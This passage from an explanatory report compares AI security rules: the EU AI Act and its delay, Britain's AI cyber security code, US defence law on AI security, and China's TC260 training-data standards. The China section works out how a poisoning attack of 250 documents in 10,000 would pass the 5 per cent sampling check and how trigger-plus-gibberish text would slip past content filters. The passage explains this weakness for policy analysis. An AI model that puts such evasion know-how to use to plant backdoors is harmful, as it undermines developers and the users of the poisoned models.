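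The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the start to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what counts as an appropriate level of security. This is hard partly because the Article requires both accuracy and robustness, and adversarial training may sacrifice some accuracy to make a system more robust.

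A general office assistant like Copilot would usually not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not have applied to EchoLeak. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever customers use them for, and is the EU's main protection against the theft of weights. It does little about distillation through ordinary accounts or false stories that chatbots find through web searches.

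Britain published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, later based a standard on the code's 13 principles. The Australian Signals Directorate lists both documents as further reading for organisations that use agents. The code recommends that developers publish cryptographic hashes of their models, which would expose a replaced file but not a backdoor already in the original.

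A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. A large health service could do this easily, but a small water company may have to accept whatever terms a supplier offers. Legal duties are more useful than contracts for small customers, and for risks that no single customer has a reason to reduce, such as the failure of a component that 100 operators share.

### Military AI

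The EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so the armed forces need their own rules. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two main provisions on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a single policy for protecting its AI against threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon.

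The act is in force, but contractors have to meet the new standards only once the Pentagon puts them into its contracts. Section 1512 mostly names attacks on software and language models, and has less to do with physical tricks such as laying tyres across a bomber or painting a patch on a boat. No security setting can prevent such tricks, so the armed forces have to use field tests like DARPA's SABER programme to find the weaknesses that the tricks exploit.

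The Pentagon is also under pressure to move quickly. ARI quotes a January 2026 memo in which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Four months later, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, signed the guidance that puts resilience before efficiency. The armed forces could follow both by adopting AI quickly for tasks such as scheduling maintenance and slowly for choosing targets. But the Pentagon has already used AI for real-time targeting in Iran, according to ARI, and in 2026 it made Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, a permanent programme to spread its use through military command.

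A slower approach also has military disadvantages, because a commander who waits for a fully tested system may lose to an opponent who did not wait. This is a reasonable argument for accepting more risk in war than in a hospital, but it does not justify skipping easy precautions such as limiting what an agent can change or practising how to work without it.

### China's rules

China's binding rules for public generative AI services deal with training data in more detail than the American measures do. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which companies use to assess their services before registering them with the authorities. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful. They must also filter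 the data they keep.

These checks mainly target content that the government does not want a chatbot to repeat, and they would be a weak defence against a backdoor. If an attacker poisoned 250 of a source's 10,000 documents, the poisoned share would be 2.5 per cent, half the limit, so the developer would accept the source even if its reviewers recognised every poisoned document. The filter might then miss those documents, because a trigger followed by gibberish contains nothing illegal.

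TC260 also helped produce a broader framework, first published in 2024, which lists data poisoning, adversarial attacks and model theft among the risks of AI. Like the British code, it is advisory. China's binding rules on generative AI exempt organisations that do not offer it to the public, so a factory that uses a language model only for its own staff is instead subject to the country's general cybersecurity and data laws.
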